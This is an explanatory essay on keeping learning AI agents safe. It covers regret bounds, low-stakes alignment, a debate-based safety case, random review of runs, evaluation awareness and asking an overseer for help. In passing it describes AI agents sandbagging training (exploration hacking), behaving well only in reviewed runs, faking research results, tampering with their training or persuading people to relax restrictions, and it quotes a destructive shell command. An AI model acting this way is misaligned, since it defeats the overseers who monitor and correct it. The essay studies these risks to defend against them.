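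The model's verdicts can also serve as training labels, which removes the wait for human labels but adds the model's errors. For an agent that has done 1,000 tasks, going from d = 9 to d = 0 lowers the adversarial bound by 7.8. If the model mislabels a fraction δ of states and the human reviewer makes no errors, the model's labels add uTδ = 200δ to the bound. Using them therefore lowers the bound overall only if δ is below 3.9%. After 10,000 tasks, the delay adds less to the bound and the limit on δ falls to 0.6%, because regret averages out over time and systematic errors don't. A developer can train on the model's labels at first and replace them with the reviewer's as those arrive.

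## Actions that cannot be undone

An agent with a 0.1% chance of causing an irreparable disaster at each step has only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 steps without one. Its average loss of 0.001 per step would still look excellent in a regret bound, which adds up losses instead of multiplying the chances of avoiding disaster at each step.

If the payoff of a step is the chance of avoiding disaster at that step, given that none has happened yet, then the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is the product of the payoffs. Three agents can have the same sum of payoffs over 1,000 steps but very different chances of avoiding disaster altogether.

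| Payoffs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 at every step | 999 | 37% |
| 0.5 at two steps, 1 at the rest | 999 | 25% |
| 0 at one step, 1 at the rest | 999 | 0% |

Low average regret doesn't protect the agent either. Suppose an agent runs for T steps with no resets, and its chance of disaster per step shrinks like 1/√T, a typical no-regret rate. That chance is 10% in a run of 100 steps and 1% in a run of 10,000. But the chance of surviving the whole run falls from one in 38,000 to practically zero, because the sum of the per-step risks rises from 10 to 100. To be safe over long runs, the agent needs this sum, not just the average, to go to zero as T grows. If the chance per step shrinks like 1/T^1.5, the agent survives 90% of 100-step runs and 99% of 10,000-step runs.

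### The low-stakes argument

One way to avoid the problem is to use the agent only where no single decision can do much harm. Paul Christiano called this case "low-stakes" alignment in 2021. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) used the concept in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

Christiano's argument has four premises:

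1. Each decision matters little. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the final outcome if the agent acts well from then on. This resembles recoverability u, but it also counts harm after the task ends. The premise rules out an agent that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.
2. The labels are good, meaning that the training signal ranks decisions by their real consequences.
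3. Retraining continues for as long as the agent is in use, on the decisions it actually faces. Nobody has to predict those situations in advance.
4. Latency is short. If a correction reaches the agent k decisions after the mistake, ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake.

Under these premises, distribution shift causes losses only during a limited period of adaptation. Suppose the coding agent's company introduces a new deployment tool, and the agent misuses it every time until the next retraining. If each misuse wastes two steps and retraining takes effect after 50 decisions, the agent wastes at most ρk = 100 steps because of the change.

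The formal goal is for the total outcome over N decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most the order of

ρk√N

The derivation uses the handover argument behind the uTε bound, with ρ as the most that one decision can cost. Standard online learning then keeps the total shortfall to order ρ√N when the losses are convex and k = 1. (For longer delays, the theorem of Joulani and colleagues would replace the factor k with √k.)

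Ignoring constants, with ρ = 2 and k = 50, the average shortfall per decision is at most about 0.1 steps after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. If the agent can delete a database that took 100,000 steps to build, this limit falls below one step per decision only after 25 trillion decisions.

A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so Christiano offers the regret bound for such models as a plausible heuristic. He also warns that an agent can do harm even when the stakes are low, because things could get steadily worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand well enough to label correctly.

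### Online training in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

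People may be unable to judge this work directly, so the training signal comes from debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a model that simulates human judges picks the winner. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both sides. The argument has four main claims that roughly match the low-stakes premises.

| Claim | Role in the low-stakes argument | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
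| Training has brought the debaters close to their best play | The learning method works | A debater deliberately holds back |
| At best play, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases | Good labels | Judges share a bias, or false arguments are too hard to refute |
| Online training keeps the error rate below ε in use | Continual retraining with short latency | Updates come too late, or the agent interferes with them |
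| An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome | Small individual decisions | A few bad actions are enough, or the restrictions fail |

While the agent is deployed, the developers use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and they retrain the agent every k steps. The final paper has to pass a stricter test, in which a separately trained "checker" debates it several times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

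Because debate labels are imperfect, Buhl and colleagues add a second term to the regret bound:

ρk√N + ρε′N

Here ε′ is the share of answers that are still wrong even when both debaters play close to their best. With k = 50 and ε′ = 0.1%, the first term is larger until about 2.5 billion decisions. After that the second term is larger, and retraining doesn't shrink it relative to N. Systematic label errors had the same effect in the term uTδ.

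For the fourth claim, let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. Suppose Z = 50 and the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets with an error rate of 0.1%, and so averages ten errors. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more is below one in a billion billion. But an agent could also behave perfectly in 80% of periods and take 50 bad actions in each of the others. Its error rate would still be 0.1%, and it would sabotage one period in five. An average error rate supports the fourth claim much better if errors are independent than if the agent coordinates them. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about what each error does, so the claim needs either a Z far above the average number of errors or evidence that errors don't cluster.

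Resets keep errors from accumulating across periods, unless the agent interferes with the reset or its copies coordinate. In the discussion of UK AISI's forum post of the paper, one of the paper's authors agreed that the fourth claim is the weakest part. They were especially concerned that the restrictions might not hold, because the agent could persuade people to relax them or tamper with its own online training.

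The third and fourth claims fail when a few actions can do great harm. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying something like online training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They expect this to help with the third claim but not to fully restore the fourth.

### Agents that behave differently under observation

The safety case also assumes that the model doesn't deliberately underperform in training. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, a strategy known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that a debater isn't passing up large rewards, but they don't yet know how to get it and call this "a major gap". One idea is to freeze a debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't underperforming.

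A critic in the forum discussion argues that a general solution would be almost as hard as alignment itself. For example, a model might know a secret password that developers could easily check but that ordinary exploration would never produce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models trained to underperform on purpose can resist later reinforcement learning, although monitors could detect the simple forms studied.

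Data aggregation is less vulnerable in one respect, because the overseer's labels show the agent actions it would never try on its own. But the agent still influences which states get labelled. Suppose something in the agent's input reveals whether a reviewer will see the run. If the agent copies the reviewer exactly in reviewed runs and deletes a database in the others, its error rate on labelled states is zero in every round, and so is its regret. The theorem still holds, but only for states like those in the reviewed runs. More rounds of labelling don't help, because the reviewer never sees the other runs.

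Reviewing a random sample of finished runs restores the connection, as long as the agent can't predict which runs will be chosen. If reviewers check 5% of runs, the first bad run they catch will be, on average, the 20th bad run. That may be soon enough for bad edits under version control, but it is too late for deleted databases, since an average of 19 deletions would go unnoticed before reviewers caught one.

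Recent models show some of the abilities such behaviour would require. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions might affect its training. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. The same reasoning could help a model with bad goals keep them by behaving well until training ends. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model.

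Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A reviewer who searches the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test could therefore miss most cases.

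It is less clear whether recognising a test changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that made the model suspicious in half of all episodes would give an unsafe rate of 31.5% when the real rate was 39%. But in one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

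More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's awareness of being evaluated was much closer to its level in real use in simulated deployments than in traditional tests. Simulating deployment brings the tested states closer to the real ones, but a model that looks for the small remaining differences may still find them.

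### Asking before the first mistake

In low-stakes training, the agent can make mistakes and be corrected afterwards. When the first mistake could be fatal, the agent has to learn without trying the dangerous action, which it can do by asking the overseer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that either acts or queries the overseer at each step. When it queries, the agent takes the overseer's action without guessing first. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

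The goal is for the agent to avoid disaster almost as reliably as the overseer. Regret is the product of the overseer's payoffs minus the product of the agent's, both computed on the states the agent faces. As the number of steps T grows, both regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the overseer must go to zero.

The agent also needs some way to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation": the overseer's action in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding disaster after action a in state x, then for any two states x and x′

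|μ(x, π*(x)) − μ(x, π*(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a fixed number. Suppose L = 1 and the overseer has answered a question in a state at distance 0.001. Reusing that answer then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if queries become rare as T grows, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a disaster that the overseer would certainly have avoided.

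In the proof, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, but learning which one doesn't help the agent in other sections. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action has at most a 0.005% chance of causing disaster. But over a million steps with 1,000 queries, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding disaster is about one in 77,000.

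The agent can do much better if the overseer's policy belongs to a learnable class. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps weights on the candidate policies, as STAGGER does, and updates them after questions asked at random times. This limits the number of mistakes.
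- It also asks whenever the nearest state in which the overseer chose the proposed action is more than a distance r away. This limits the added risk from each mistake to L × r.

If the agent makes 50 mistakes with L = 1 and r = 0.0001, the total added risk is at most 0.5%. Unlike the Bayesian imitators, this agent needs no prior over models of the overseer, but it does need to measure how similar two states are.

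For states described by n numbers, the bound on added risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of steps with a query shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table shows these factors for a million steps, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Added risk of disaster | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Over 99% |

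With n = 10, reducing the first figure to 1% would take 10⁴² steps. Describing a language-model agent's history would probably take far more than ten numbers, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle but doesn't provide a usable guarantee.

### Doing the task as well as avoiding disaster

An agent that only avoids disaster may get nothing done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward in an environment that is never reset, where some actions permanently rule out later options.

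The paper's "Heaven or Hell" example shows why the agent needs help. One first action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell them apart without trying one. Ordinary regret would not measure the harm of entering Hell, as in Arora and colleagues' example of a ruinous first move. The paper therefore compares the agent's run with a separate run by the overseer from the same starting state.

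The proof splits the difference in reward into the loss from being in worse states than the overseer would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. The agent never sees payoffs, so the bound on disaster holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, and the proof can use payoffs that represent the chance of entering a bad part of the environment. Total regret in reward is then at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk, so if that bound goes to zero, so does the average regret per step.

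With n = 10 and a million steps, the new bound still allows an average loss of about 53% of the maximum reward per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting from recorded demonstrations could considerably reduce the number of queries, because the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

### Two similar shell commands

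Local generalisation is a questionable assumption for a coding agent. Consider these two commands:

- `rm -rf build/*`
- `rm -rf build /*`

A command to delete "build/*" empties a folder called "build". An extra space, as in "build /*", makes "/*" a separate target, so the command tries to delete almost everything on the machine that the agent has permission to delete.

Suppose a monitor has to allow or block each command, and the overseer has allowed the first. If the monitor reuses that verdict for the second, the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 1 to nearly 0. The text of the two commands differs by one character, so L has to be at least about 1 per character. To keep the added risk from a mistake below 0.1%, the monitor can reuse verdicts only within a distance of 0.001 characters. It therefore has to ask about every command whose exact text it hasn't seen, so the assumption still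 holds but no longer saves any questions.

Using a language model to convert the commands into lists of numbers doesn't necessarily help. If the two commands' lists are 0.01 apart, L is at least about 100, and the monitor can reuse a verdict only for commands within 0.00001 of the one already judged. With ten numbers per command, halving this distance can multiply the number of questions by about 1,000.

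Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would not be similar under a better description of the situation. For the shell commands, a better description might list the files each command would delete. A dry run could show 12 files for the first command and 400,000 for the second, a large enough difference to trigger a question. This description would also group commands that look different but delete the same files.

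Such a description must be available to the algorithm, not just exist, because the algorithm uses it to measure distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built. The description can also omit something important, such as a change in what a deployment script does while its name stays the same. The old and new situations are then at distance zero, and no value of L satisfies the assumption.

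A developer who can't describe commands well enough can instead limit the damage they do. With hourly snapshots of the whole machine, the developer might lose an hour of work to the second command, plus the time needed to restore the files. This works only if the snapshots are stored where the agent can't delete them, and restoring a snapshot can't undo a command that sends customer data outside the company.
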